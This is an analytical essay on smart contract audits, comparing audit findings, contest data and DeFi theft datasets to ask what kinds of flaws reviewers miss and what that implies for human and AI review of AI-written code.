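# What smart contract audit outcomes reveal about the limits of reviewing AI-written code

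## How smart contracts are reviewed and why the failures can be counted

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. The program runs as written whenever someone sends it a valid transaction, and it often holds or moves money. Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of financial services built from such programs. A DeFi lending protocol, for example, is a set of contracts that takes deposits, lends them out against collateral and sells the collateral if its price drops too far, with no bank employee approving any step. *DeFi Auditing*, by Feng, Hitsch and colleagues, puts the value held in DeFi at more than $110 billion in 2022.

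Nobody can edit a contract's code once it is deployed, so a team can't patch a flaw as it would in ordinary software. The flawed contract keeps running and holding deposits, and anyone can call it. Many teams therefore have users call a small fixed contract, known as a proxy, which forwards each call to a second contract. An administrator can later point the proxy at a new version. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, links this practice to a rise in the share of published audit findings that involve setting up and upgrading contracts, from about 4% in 2022 to about 11% in 2025. A proxy lets a team repair its code, but the version running next year may differ from the one an auditor read, and whoever controls the upgrade key can change what happens to the money.

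The contracts are only part of a DeFi system, and an attacker can also enter through any of the other parts. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) lists what these can include: bridges, which move assets between blockchains; oracles, which feed in outside data such as prices; the people or machines that hold signing keys; the website through which users reach the contracts; and the cloud services behind all of these.

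### From frozen code to published report

An audit is a time-limited expert review of a specific version of the code. It begins when the developers stop changing the program and hand over a snapshot, which a version-control system labels with a unique identifier (a hash). The auditors and client then agree on the scope, which sets the files, version and parts of the system to review. According to Beyer, auditors usually read the source code of one snapshot and do not examine how the signers store their keys, how the team builds and deploys the software, where it hosts the website, or the outside packages the project depends on. A thief may therefore use a stolen key to rob a protocol whose auditors did everything they had agreed to do.

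Auditors next examine the code with tools and read it themselves. Feng and colleagues reconstructed this step from 45 audit reports by nine well-known firms and from the firms' websites. All nine firms used static analysis, in which a tool checks the code for suspicious patterns without running it. Five used symbolic execution, which replaces concrete inputs with symbols to explore many paths through the program. These counts may be slightly high because the researchers assumed that each firm's audits used every tool the firm had developed.

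Five of the firms used fuzzing, which runs the code on many generated inputs to see whether any violates a stated property or crashes the program. Five used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every case the proof covers. Both techniques usually depend on someone first writing down an invariant, a property that should hold after every operation, such as a lending protocol's assets never falling below what it owes.

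Choosing the property takes judgment. Sherlock, a security company that has run both audits and contests, gives an example in its *Criteria for Issue Validity*. A project's documentation requires a variable to always match the amount of a certain token in the contract. Any user can break that rule by donating tokens, but nobody is worse off, so a report of it is invalid. If the documentation allows an administrator to call a function only once and the code permits two calls, a report of the mismatch is valid.

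Static analysis and the other tools raise false alarms, so people at all nine firms checked the tools' output by hand. They also examined how each protocol would interact with the rest of DeFi, and at seven firms they compared the code with its documentation. Since that study, auditors have also started using language models. According to zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, nearly every auditor uses them, both to understand code and to detect flaws. Auditors still have limited time. Zellic, another audit firm, has written that its auditors must choose between concentrating on the most damaging flaws and catching every possible issue.

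Auditors call each flaw they report a finding and grade its severity, usually as critical, high, medium, low or informational. Beyer collected 23,818 public findings that 22 firms had published since the start of 2022. Critical and high grades made up 17.2% of them and medium grades 22.4%, so about two in five were serious, meaning medium or above. The rest were minor flaws and remarks on code quality. A typical example is Trail of Bits' *Sherlock Protocol V2* (2021). In four weeks of effort, the auditors reported nine findings: two high, two medium, two low, two informational, and one, about the compiler's optimizations, that they left as "undetermined".

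The developers then respond. A report normally describes each flaw, recommends a repair and records what became of it. Feng and colleagues found four labels for this outcome: resolved, partially resolved, acknowledged, and no information. "Acknowledged" means that the client knows of the flaw but may not have repaired it, so a flaw that the auditors published can still be present in the running contract.

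### Contests and bounties

In an audit contest, a project opens its code to many reviewers at once and pays them from a prize pool. Tong, in *Choosing an Audit Competition*, calls the format a hybrid of an audit and a bug bounty. It has a deadline and a fixed cost, like an audit, but draws a crowd of reviewers, as a bug bounty does. The best-documented contests are Code4rena's, which by its own account averaged more than 100 participants. Anyone could register, and the code stayed open for one to three weeks. For serious flaws, most entrants had to supply a working test that demonstrated the problem. A judge then ruled on each submission, the project and the entrants had 48 hours to object, and the valid findings usually went into a public report.

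The grades had written definitions. A flaw was High if assets could be stolen, lost or compromised through it, directly or by a realistic indirect route. It was Medium if assets were not at direct risk but the protocol might stop working properly, or might leak value under stated assumptions. According to Code4rena, judges had previously worked without such a scale and had sometimes doubted their own rulings.

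When a hundred people read the same files, many report the same flaw. Two submissions count as duplicates if they have the same root cause, meaning that one reasonable repair would fix both. Duplicates reduce pay. Under the formula in Code4rena's *Awarding*, if n people report the same High flaw, each receives 10 × 0.85^(n−1) ÷ n shares of the pool. For a Medium flaw, the 10 becomes a 3. Dividing by n splits the reward among the finders, and the 0.85 factor shrinks the total, so together they earn less than a lone finder would.

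| People reporting the same High flaw | Shares for each | Shares for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 8.50 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 5.22 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 0.03 | 0.54 |

In the platform's worked example, the only person to report one High flaw earns about $4,799, including a 30% bonus for the submission that goes into the report. In the same contest, 19 people report another High flaw, and an ordinary full-credit share for that one is about $17. An entrant who expects others to find the obvious flaws therefore does better to look for less obvious ones. Runtime Verification, an audit firm, describes a 2024 contest in which one entrant took more than $500,000 of a $1.1 million prize.

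Contest rules also shaped what the reports included. Code4rena ran an AI reviewer on the code of every contest and paid nothing for flaws the reviewer had already found. Flaws from earlier audits generally counted as known too. Judges assumed that administrators were trustworthy and that users checked their transactions before signing, so the reports left out most problems involving stolen keys or deceived users. Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* rewards only High and Medium findings. A contest report is therefore mainly a list of serious code flaws that earlier checks had missed.

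Contests of this kind have mostly ended. Code4rena announced its closure on 13 May 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown*. By October, Sherlock had marked its contest rules as deprecated and replaced them with a product called Audit Engine. Sherlock says that an AI system in Audit Engine judges findings as they arrive.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay whoever reports a flaw, usually in a system already in use. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the largest smart contract blockchain, offers up to $250,000 for flaws in the underlying protocol. It also ran a contest for one upgrade alongside the bounty (Ethereum Foundation, 2025). Immunefi, a company that runs bounties for DeFi projects, had passed $100 million in payouts for more than 3,000 reports by June 2024, an average of about $33,000 a report (The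 Block, *Web3 bug bounty platform Immunefi surpasses $100 million in ethical hacker payouts*, 2024). Few projects use every kind of defence. zkSecurity describes the common pattern as tests and fuzzing, one or more audits before a major release, perhaps a bounty, and some monitoring.

### What recall measures

The usual score for a reviewer is recall, the share of known flaws that the reviewer finds. Suppose a contest's judges have confirmed 20 flaws in a program, and a new reviewer, human or machine, reads the same code and reports 9 of them. The reviewer's recall is 9/20, or 45%. Recall doesn't account for flaws that nobody has found yet, so it can change later. If two more flaws come to light a year later, and the reviewer had reported neither, recall falls to 9/22, or 41%.

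The list contains only flaws that earlier reviewers found, so a recall of 100% would mean only that the new reviewer found all of those. If the reviewer reports a real flaw that isn't on the list, it may even be counted as a false alarm. Flaws that every reviewer missed have to surface in some other way. Most software has no reliable way for that to happen, but in smart contracts they can surface through theft.

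### A public record and its gaps

Anyone can inspect the transactions and deployed code on a public blockchain. When an attacker drains a contract, investigators can usually see how much was taken, when, and through which function. They can often compare the attacked code with the version that an auditor read. Many audit reports are also public. Besides Beyer's collection, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shoulders of Giants*, extracted 7,711 findings from 388 Code4rena reports. Attackers have a strong incentive to be thorough, since a single flaw that the reviewers missed can be worth millions. Their attacks provide an outside check on the reviewers' work that hardly any other kind of code gets.

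Attacks test contracts unevenly because attackers go where the money is. A contract that nobody has robbed may be secure, or it may hold too little to be worth attacking. Beyer cites a study by Perez and Livshits of 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them, though some of the flags were presumably false alarms. The same doubt applies to whole blockchains. Ethereum and BNB Chain account for 89% of the incidents in Beyer's data, and Beyer points out that the others may have withstood attack or may hold too little to attract it.

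Other gaps come from what people choose not to publish. Some audits stay private, and Code4rena let its clients keep their code or their findings confidential. Gattermayer and colleagues searched for the audit history of 135 incidents from the first half of 2026, and for 32 of them the evidence was too incomplete to tell whether there had been an audit. Victims who can keep an incident quiet may do so, and then it appears in no dataset.

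The existing lists of incidents differ widely. For 2025, Beyer counts 59 incidents and $2.36 billion in losses, while Zhang and colleagues quote industry figures of 135 incidents and $3.67 billion. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules for inclusion. Beyer starts from the archive of one news site and leaves out frauds by a project's own founders and entries without a credible loss figure. Gattermayer and colleagues searched more widely and included many small cases, with a median loss of $413,000. A few very large thefts also dominate any dollar total, with eight of Beyer's 218 incidents accounting for half of all the losses. Percentages by count and by money can therefore support different conclusions, and either can change with the choice of list. Beyer and two of the three people who compiled the 2026 dataset work for audit firms.

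The most serious limitation is that incident datasets include only the protocols that attackers hit, not the total number audited. If 50 audited protocols lost money in some year, they might be 50 out of 60 or 50 out of 5,000. Gattermayer and colleagues therefore say that their dataset cannot be used to estimate how effective audits are. Beyer also insists that audit findings and thefts cannot be treated as samples of the same thing. Findings are flaws that a reviewer caught, often in time for a repair, while thefts exploited the flaws that remained, including those in parts of the system that no reviewer had agreed to examine.

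So the record is poor evidence for how much safer an audit makes a protocol, but much better evidence for what kinds of flaw get past reviewers. Each well-documented theft can be traced to a particular piece of code, or to a key or website outside it, and compared with what the auditors were given to review. Smart contracts are small programs reviewed by specialists, and everyone involved knows that a mistake may cost millions. The flaws that paid experts miss under those conditions can help us judge what to expect of review when AI writes much of the code and there is far more of it to read.

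## Four views of why audited code is still exploited

When attackers steal users' money from an audited protocol, they may have exploited something the auditors never looked at, or a flaw in code the auditors read and let pass. People who study these losses disagree about which causes matter most, and so about what a project should pay for next. Four views recur in research papers and company publications. Most of them predate serious thought about AI-written code, so some of their advice on it has to be inferred.

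### Most losses come through parts nobody reviewed

Gattermayer and colleagues, who compiled the ack3 incident dataset, argue that people often call a whole project "audited" even though the audit's scope may leave out much of what an attacker could reach. On this view, the reviewers mostly did their job, and attackers exploited parts of the project that the audit didn't cover.

The standard example is the largest theft of early 2026, from Kelp DAO. Its bridge released tokens once a single outside verifier confirmed a message from another blockchain. Relying on one verifier was a common default setting. Attackers compromised servers that the verifier depended on, and the bridge released tokens in response to a false message. OpenZeppelin, an audit firm, points out that every contract worked as designed. The weakness was in how the team had set up an outside service, so OpenZeppelin judges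 that no code audit would have caught it.

Beyer makes the more general point that even a skilled auditor cannot find a stolen key or a deceived signer by reading source code. Before the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, auditors had reviewed the contract, but nobody had audited the interface the signers used to approve transactions. Beyer calls audits "narrowly effective but broadly incomplete". The *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) from Hacken, another audit firm, also attributes most of that quarter's losses to compromised people, keys and infrastructure.

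If this view is right, a better reviewer of the same files would prevent little of the loss. We would also expect the worst thefts to hit custodians, bridges and exchanges, whose security depends heavily on keys and procedures.

The proposed remedy is to review more of the system and keep the review current. Gattermayer and colleagues want each audit report to identify the exact code versions, deployed addresses, exclusions, privileged roles and dependencies. They also want teams to repeat the review after relevant changes and compare the running code with the audited code. A draft Ethereum standard, ERC-7512, would put a record of each audit on the blockchain, including its date and the deployment it covers. Beyer would add separate assessments of how a team stores keys, approves transactions, builds its software and chooses outside packages. OpenZeppelin suggests asking, for every integration,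 what the worst outcome would be if an attacker took over one off-chain component, and for a bridge that outcome should never be the loss of all funds.

The argument implies that reviews of AI-written code will go out of date faster, because a model can rewrite a module in minutes. A reviewer would also need to know what else the coding agent could change, such as build scripts or dependencies. In *AI is transforming smart contract audits, but it will not replace human auditors*, Beyer's firm, Oak Security, also complains that clients increasingly bring bloated AI-generated code that their own developers do not fully understand. The code's tests may reach every line and still check nothing meaningful. Oak Security would use AI to detect patterns and set up tests, and have people review the protocol's logic and economics.

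### Reviewers miss flaws in code they do read

Contest platforms focus on how many people read the same code. Code4rena's *C4 Competitive Audits* has the slogan "More eyes on your code = more vulnerabilities found". Elsewhere, Code4rena gives confirmation bias as the reason. Two auditors who have settled on an idea of how a protocol works may read the code as confirming it, while someone with a different background reads it without that preconception.

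Tong argues in *Why We Acquired Code4rena* that a small team on a fixed schedule may also lack time for less critical code, which a crowd can cover. Tong adds that unknown entrants regularly outperform established auditors, which makes it hard for a client to get the same result by hiring a few well-known names.

The most careful defence of the idea comes from outside the platforms. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* is Joran Honig's analysis of about three years of Code4rena reports for that audit firm. Honig worked out the smallest group of entrants who could have found everything in each contest. That group did not grow as the contests grew, which seems to count against the idea because a client could in theory have paid only those few people, but nobody can identify them in advance. When Honig added entrants in an order based on estimated skill,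 more people generally meant more findings, with diminishing returns. Top-ranked entrants also tended to report flaws that nobody else had found, and from this Honig concludes that one should always expect more bugs.

Sherlock now applies the argument to machines as well. The company tested AI tools, general-purpose models and human researchers on the same code, and concluded that they fail in different ways and that none came close to finding everything.

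Each additional reviewer should therefore find serious flaws that the others missed, though fewer each time, and a reviewer who works differently from the others should find more of them than a reviewer who works the same way. This depends on reviewers' misses being at least partly independent, because a hundred reviewers who all overlooked the same flaws would do little better than one.

Sherlock recommends mixing models, specialised tools and people, and measuring what each contributes, because the best performer changes from one codebase to the next. For AI-written code, this is a reason not to use the model that wrote a program as its only reviewer, since it may miss its own mistaken assumptions.

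### AI reviewers are becoming good and cheap enough to close much of the gap

Expert reviewers are expensive, which is one reason audits are short and crowdsourced reviews need large prize pools. An AI reviewer that costs a few dollars a run can reread the code after every change.

Xue, She and colleagues (2026), in *Shuttle*, have perhaps the best argument that such reviewers will keep improving. They treat a missed flaw as a defect in the reviewer's working procedure, which engineers can locate and repair. Their AI reviewer works in steps, and they describe four ways for it to lose a flaw:

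- The relevant functions never appear together in one review unit, so the model never sees how they interact.
- The model has the right functions in view but never forms the right suspicion.
- One step notices the problem, then passes on a summary too vague for the next step to use.
- The last step receives everything it needs and wrongly dismisses the flaw as harmless.

All four look the same in the final report because the finding is missing. Shuttle records what every step read and wrote, finds the step where the clue disappeared, and proposes a change to that step without changing the underlying model. In November 2026, the resulting reviewer finished near the top of a live contest with hundreds of human entrants.

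OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes its benchmark as a "call to action" for developers to make AI-assisted auditing part of their ordinary work. OpenAI developed EVMbench, a set of tasks built from known contract flaws, with the investment firm Paradigm. OpenAI expects AI to transform both attack and defence. zkSecurity argues that the need for better defence is urgent because even an unreliable AI tool is useful to an attacker when attempts are cheap and only one has to succeed. Small protocols that were once not worth attacking become targets, and many of them could never have afforded a thorough human audit.

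On this view, recall should rise with each generation of models and with better procedures for using them, and AI reviewers should find some flaws that human auditors missed. The view also implies that AI should review each change to AI-written code when the coding agent makes it, because machine reading time can grow in step with the amount of code that models produce, while human reading time can't.

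Others doubt that AI can audit code alone. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, object that the benchmark tested few combinations of model and software and relied on contest data, so its results only weakly support the hope of fully automated auditing. Mansouri, in *AI Smart Contract Audit*, distinguishes bug bounties from audits. A bounty hunter needs to find some serious flaw in any protocol, and AI is already good at that. An auditor has to find as many flaws as possible in a particular protocol and then say whether it is ready to deploy. Mansouri, who works for the audit firm Dedaub and ran AI reviewers on code that its staff had already audited, would not rely on AI alone for an audit.

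Sceptical claims about AI reviewers go out of date quickly. Zellic (2025) wrote that the best people still far outperformed the best AI systems. A year later, the contest result in *Shuttle* makes that hard to defend as a general claim. Mansouri also found that a single prompt to a new flagship model did better than the elaborate AI pipelines of four months earlier. Mansouri's distinction holds up better than Zellic's claim because it concerns what remains after a good review.

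### Reading code cannot show that flaws are absent

An audit that reports no serious flaws shows only that one team found none in the time it had. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* describes how Balancer, an exchange protocol, suffered a very large theft in November 2025 because a calculation rounded in the wrong direction. Trail of Bits had reported the same rounding problem in a related part of the system in 2021, but could not determine whether anyone could exploit it. A rounding error of one indivisible unit of a token looks trivial and may become profitable only in a pool with little money and particular settings. A reviewer has little hope of checking every such combination by reading the code.

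Trail of Bits recommends that developers write down every invariant that concerns rounding and lost precision, preferably during design, with an informal proof or explanation for each. The familiar rule that rounding must favour the protocol is too coarse because it can miss edge cases that arise when a user performs several operations in a row. The developers then test the invariants, partly through mutation testing, in which a tool introduces small errors into the code and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, they were not checking the part that the tool changed. Fuzzing comes next, and formal verification can give further assurance. Developers also need to keep the invariants and tests up to date. A function that correctly rounds up today may need to round down after an update, and each new kind of theft is a reason to look for gaps in the tests.

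The other half of the advice is for attacks that get through anyway. Trail of Bits recommends automated alerts for suspicious activity and controls that limit the damage: caps on how fast money can leave, delays before sensitive changes take effect, and people with the authority to pause the system. These can help even against a type of attack that nobody had recognised, whereas the other remedies all require a person or a model to notice the problem beforehand.

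So we should expect serious flaws to remain in code that good reviewers have read, including flaws of kinds they know well. Testing the code against stated properties should expose some of these flaws, and protocols that limit damage should lose less when an attack succeeds. Neither safeguard depends on who wrote the code, so both can apply to AI-written programs. Mutation testing is a natural way to address Oak Security's complaint about tests that check nothing, and Trail of Bits has released two mutation testing tools designed for AI agents to use.

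Someone still has to choose the right properties to prove. zkSecurity warns that a proof may establish the wrong theorem, or leave out a value that an attacker controls. Unproved code may also use a proved component incorrectly. People therefore have to review the specification and its assumptions with as much suspicion as the program itself.

### Where the views are compatible

These explanations are largely compatible, and the Balancer theft supports two of them. Trail of Bits had noticed the rounding problem but had not determined how serious it was. When the firm reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, the agreed scope excluded the mathematical library containing the flaw.

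The remedies also work well together. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits prepared to review a system written in an unfamiliar language with almost no tools. Before the code review began, the firm's AI agents spent months building analysis software and writing machine-checked proofs, and this work uncovered real security flaws. AI made the system's properties easier to check, in addition to any help it gave by reading the code. Gattermayer and colleagues, whose main concern is scope, recommend fuzzing that follows a reviewer's chosen paths across several components. Tong regards small expert teams and crowds as complementary, and Beyer says the same of code review and operational security. zkSecurity would use nearly all the remedies: low-effort tests and AI tools running continuously, repeated human audits, proofs of the most critical properties,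 and then bounties and monitoring.

This disagreement affects which safeguard a project should choose when it can afford only one more. A second audit is worth buying if the first team probably missed something serious, but it is of little use if thieves mostly bypass the code.

### What the holders sell

Almost everyone quoted here has something to sell, and they often attribute exploits to a problem their product addresses. ack3 offers reviews with an AI scan that extends beyond the agreed scope, which is the gap its dataset documents. ack3 declares this interest. OpenZeppelin's account of the Kelp DAO theft ends with an offer of continuous security coverage. Audit firms also benefit from blaming losses on keys and infrastructure, because this clears the auditors. QuillAudits attributed most of the losses in early 2026 to "trust failures" in the same newsletter that advertised its own record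 of no exploits.

Tong was recommending that clients buy both dedicated-team audits and contests just as Zellic, which sold the audits, acquired Code4rena, which ran contests. Zellic warns that some contest platforms advertise hundreds of "high-severity findings" without saying that many are duplicates. Runtime Verification, which sells audits by dedicated teams, advises against spending a whole security budget on a contest. Honig's firm also competes with contests, but Honig's analysis still finds that larger crowds help, which makes it more persuasive. Honig also tells readers not to treat the results as a case for ending contests.

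*Shuttle* has eight authors, three of whom work for CertiK, another audit firm. OpenAI sells access to models, and was expanding a trial of its own security agent when it published EVMbench. Most of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark came from contests on Code4rena, a platform Paradigm had backed (The Block, *Zellic acquires Paradigm-backed smart contract audit platform Code4rena*, 2024). The sceptics have interests too. Dedaub, Oak Security and BlockSec, where Zhou works, are security firms that could lose business if AI review were enough. Trail of Bits develops the fuzzing tools it recommends. It had also audited Balancer, so its account of the theft is partly a defence of its own work.

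These interests probably affect the choice of examples and the recommendations more than the facts, many of which anyone can check against public transactions and reports. They may also affect whether a firm leads with the money lost or the number of incidents.

### The questions that divide them

Beyer, like Gattermayer and colleagues, expects that most exploited flaws were in code the auditors had not reviewed. If most were in reviewed code, widening the scope of audits would leave much of the problem in place. The proportion depends partly on whether a file still counts as reviewed after someone has changed it or connected it to a system the auditors never saw.

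**Does an extra reviewer add anything?** Both sides expect the gains from adding reviewers to shrink eventually. The dispute is over how soon that happens and whether the flaws that later reviewers find are serious enough to justify the cost.

**Do AI reviewers miss what people miss?** If they do, adding AI to a human audit makes the review cheaper and faster but leaves the most dangerous flaws undetected. If they miss different flaws, even a mediocre AI reviewer could be worth having. High recall doesn't show which is true, because a reviewer can score well by finding the flaws that everyone finds.

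The audit record may not carry over to AI-written code, because nearly all of it comes from code written mostly by people, and models may make different mistakes from the ones auditors have learned to look for. The case for limiting damage assumes little about who or what wrote the code. Estimates of how many flaws a given reviewer will catch are much less certain to apply, since they are based on the mistakes of human programmers.

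## Whether the exploited flaws lay in code that had been reviewed

Determining whether attackers mostly exploit audited code or bypass it requires checking, for each theft, whether the part that failed was within the agreed scope of the victim's audits. Gattermayer and colleagues did this for the first half of 2026. Beyer covers four years, and Feng and colleagues cover an earlier four-year period, but both address the question less directly.

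### Checking thefts against audit scope

Gattermayer and colleagues collected 135 incidents from 1 January to 29 June 2026, with combined losses of about $940 million. They started with a list of hacks from the data site DefiLlama and added cases from social media, company statements and exploit databases. They then looked for every public audit report that predated each attack and read the ones they found. They found earlier audits for 68 incidents and, after a proper search, none for another 35. The other 32 are the unclear cases mentioned earlier.

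An incident counted as inside scope if at least one audit had covered the affected code. Ideally, the audited version matched the affected code exactly, but when no version match was possible, it was enough that the code fell within the audit's stated scope. An incident counted as outside scope if no audit had covered the affected code and at least one had clearly excluded it.

| Attack path, for the 68 incidents with a known earlier audit | Incidents | Reported loss |
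|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope of every known audit | 46 | $681.0 million |
| Inside the scope of at least one | 20 | $35.2 million |
| Unresolved | 2 | $5.1 million |

Incidents outside the audits' scope made up 68% of the cases and 94.4% of the money lost. Two thefts account for most of that money: Kelp DAO ($292 million) and Drift, a futures exchange that lost $285 million after attackers gained control of its administrators' signing authority. Without those two, the outside-scope share of the money falls to 72.1%. The average loss from attacks outside the audits' scope is then about $2.4 million, not much more than the $1.8 million average for attacks inside it.

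The 46 incidents labeled "outside scope" include the theft of a signing key that the Taiko bridge used off the blockchain, a third-party script on the website of the betting market Polymarket, and stolen credentials that let attackers go through GitHub and cloud servers to gain the authority to create Resolv's tokens. Reviewing the contract code would not have caught these. But the label also covers contracts that a team deployed after its audit or never sent to an auditor, and an ordinary code review might well have found the flaws in those. The published totals don't separate these groups, so it is unclear how many of the 46 incidents code review could have prevented.

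The classification could be wrong in either direction. An unpublished audit may have covered code that the researchers counted as unreviewed, and some of the 20 inside-scope cases may involve code that changed after the auditors read it, because the researchers did not require a version match. Only one person classified each case, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed. Reclassifying five of the 68 incidents would move the inside-scope share by about seven percentage points.

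For the 20 inside-scope incidents, the researchers also measured the time from the closest relevant audit to the attack. It ranged from 3 to 56 months, with a median of 18. Three audits were less than six months old, nine were between 6 and 23 months old, and eight were at least two years old. Of the three recent audits, the researchers matched the reviewed code exactly for Makina and Ekubo.

The median audit age of about 18 months among exploited contracts is not evidence that audits go stale if the typical audited contract in use in 2026, including those nobody attacked, was also about 18 months past its review. Gattermayer and colleagues warn that audit age measures only elapsed time. The older cases do show that a flaw can remain in reviewed code for years before anyone exploits it, at least where the code had not changed.

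### What auditors report and what thieves use

Beyer compared the 23,818 audit findings described earlier with 218 incidents from January 2022 to March 2026, which together cost about $7.76 billion. The incidents came from the archive of rekt.news, a site that reports on crypto thefts. Software sorted the findings into about twenty categories, first by their titles and then by the surrounding text, and a language model classified many of the rest.

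Beyer mainly compares each category's share of findings with its share of the money lost. Each category's share of incidents, which can be calculated from Beyer's counts, is worth adding to the comparison.

| Category | Share of audit findings | Share of incidents | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | negligible | 21% | 24.4% |
| Phishing and social engineering | negligible | 6% | 19.5% |
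| Access control | 9.8% | 14% | 12.8% |
| Manipulated prices or oracles | 4.3% | 20% | 8.6% |
| Errors in program logic | 14.6% | 17% | 3.8% |
| Arithmetic | 5.4% | 3% | 3.7% |
| Reentrancy | 2.1% | 6% | 3.3% |

(Reentrancy is a flaw in which a contract calls outside code before it has finished updating its own records.)

Audit findings match thefts much more closely by number of incidents than by money lost. Logic errors are the largest category of findings, and they caused 17% of the thefts but under 4% of the losses, because those thefts averaged $8 million each, against $126 million for phishing. Stolen keys and phishing are underrepresented in audit findings on either measure. So is price manipulation, which caused a fifth of the incidents but makes up only about 4% of the findings. Audit scope can't fully explain the gap for price manipulation, because the problem is at least partly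 visible in code and design.

Even a large mismatch between the flaws auditors find and the flaws thieves exploit would be hard to interpret, because flaws that auditors catch in time rarely lead to thefts. If audits worked perfectly on everything in their scope, the two sets of flaws would not overlap at all.

Beyer found that 105 of the 218 incidents, or 48%, hit protocols with at least one earlier public audit, and that these accounted for about 55% of the losses. Beyer argues that most of the 105 had causes outside the audited scope. As evidence, Beyer lists the twelve largest in a table and places nine of them in categories that a contract audit does not normally cover. One of the nine is the $80 million theft from Fei and Rari, which the same table attributes to reentrancy, a standard contract flaw, so the number should be eight at most. For the other three, Beyer says the vulnerable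 version came after the audit, lay outside its scope, or involved "a path not fully enumerated during review". The last of these sounds like a flaw that reviewers missed.

The twelve largest thefts are also unrepresentative of the remaining 93, because the biggest losses tend to come from stolen keys and deceived signers. Of all 218 incidents, audited or not, Beyer attributes 69 to keys, phishing, compromised suppliers or hijacked votes. Beyer may still be right about the 105, and the ack3 figures suggest the same, but Beyer did not check each incident against the scope of the victim's audits.

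Beyer's figures also contradict the paper's claim that critical and high findings stayed within 15–17% of the total in every complete year. Their share was 22.7% in 2022 and then 16.8%, 16.0% and 15.0% in the three years that followed, so the range holds only from 2023. Beyer takes the claimed stability as a sign that the problem of reviewing code is about where it was in 2022, but the share fell every year. The decline may mean that code improved, or only that different firms were publishing, since the number of firms with public reports grew from twelve in 2022 to seventeen in 2024.

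### What earlier audit reports had said about the flaw

Feng and colleagues looked at attacks between April 2018 and April 2022 and asked what the victims' audit reports had said about the flaw that attackers later used. They counted 189 exploited flaws, 140 of them in projects without an audit and 43 in audited ones. (Those two numbers leave six unaccounted for.)

In 7 of the 43 audited projects, the report had mentioned the exploited flaw. Three of those teams did nothing about it, one partly repaired it, two repaired it, and the outcome for the last was unclear. The paper does not explain how attackers could use a repaired flaw, though presumably the repair was incomplete or came too late.

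In 11 projects, the auditors had looked for that type of flaw and not found it. Most were familiar problems. Five were missing checks or logic, and three were calls to untrusted contracts. In the remaining 25, the report did not mention the flaw. Some of those flaws must have been outside the audit's scope, while others may have been in code that the auditors read without thinking of the problem. Feng and colleagues could not tell from the reports which was which.

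At least 18 of the 43 cases, or 42%, therefore involved a flaw that auditors had reported or tried to find. That is higher than the 29% of incidents that Gattermayer and colleagues placed within an audit's scope, but the difference does not show a trend. The 42% is based on what reports said about a flaw, while the 29% is based on whether an audit covered the affected part. The 43 cases also date from a period when auditing was much newer.

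Feng and colleagues found that audited projects had relatively few attacks through keys, insiders and outside services, and concluded that audits help against these as well. But this category includes backdoors and theft by a project's own staff, and a simpler explanation is that a team planning to rob its users has less reason to pay for an honest audit.

### Why published shares disagree

Estimates of how many hacked protocols had been audited vary widely. Halborn, an audit firm, studied the top 100 hacks from 2014 to 2024 and reports that 20% of the victims had an audit. Zealynx, a security company, quotes a figure of nearly 92% from the analytics firm AnChain.ai. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua describes a sample in which 147 of 245 attacked projects had an earlier audit.

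| Source | Incidents | Audited, by count | Audited, by money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halborn | Top 100 hacks, 2014–2024 | 20% | 10.8% |
| Feng and colleagues | Exploited flaws, 2018–2022 | 23% | not given |
| Beyer | 218 incidents, 2022–March 2026 | 48% | 55% |
| Gattermayer and colleagues | 135 incidents, January–June 2026 | 50% | 77% |
| dev.ua | 245 attacked projects | 60% | over 88% |
| AnChain.ai, quoted by Zealynx | Hacked contracts since 2020 | 92% | not given |

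Much of the disagreement comes from how "audited" is defined. In the ack3 data, 50% of cases count as audited if someone had published an audit of any part of the protocol, or 66% if the 32 unclear cases are left out. Only 15% count if the audit must have covered the part that attackers used. The same change of definition lowers the share of the money lost from 77% to 4%.

The Nomad bridge lost $190 million in August 2022. Beyer counts it as audited because it had bought an audit, while Zellic counts it as unaudited because no auditor had reviewed the vulnerable code. By that standard, Zellic classifies 15 of the 20 largest hacks as unaudited. Beyer and Zellic both started from lists kept by rekt.news.

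Halborn may be using a definition like Zellic's. An earlier Halborn report classed 34% of attacks as being on unaudited contracts and 38% as outside the scope of an audit. The remaining 28% is much closer to the later 20% than to the 66% that results from counting every project that had ever had an audit.

The share of victims that had been audited also depends on which years a list covers. Halborn's list goes back to 2014, when there were no smart contract audits. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) reports that there were only a handful of auditors as late as 2020. A list that starts later will contain a larger share of audited victims even if audits are no better or worse.

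Whether code flaws account for most losses can depend on which victims are counted. For 2025, Beyer attributes 71% of losses to attacks on people, keys, suppliers and votes, while Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* attributes 89% to flaws in protocol logic. The figures differ mainly because Immunefi leaves out centralized exchanges, which excludes the Bybit theft of about $1.4 billion. That exclusion is reasonable for a study of DeFi code, although it also suits a company that runs bounties for code flaws. It would not have the same effect on 2026, because Kelp DAO and Drift were DeFi protocols and would still be counted.

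The lists for the first half of 2026 differ in length about as much as those for 2025. According to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026), Immunefi counted 207 incidents and QuillAudits counted 87, but their loss totals were within 4% of each other, at $972 million and $935 million. The extra incidents on the longer list must be mostly small, so percentages based on the number of incidents depend on how thoroughly each firm searched for small thefts.

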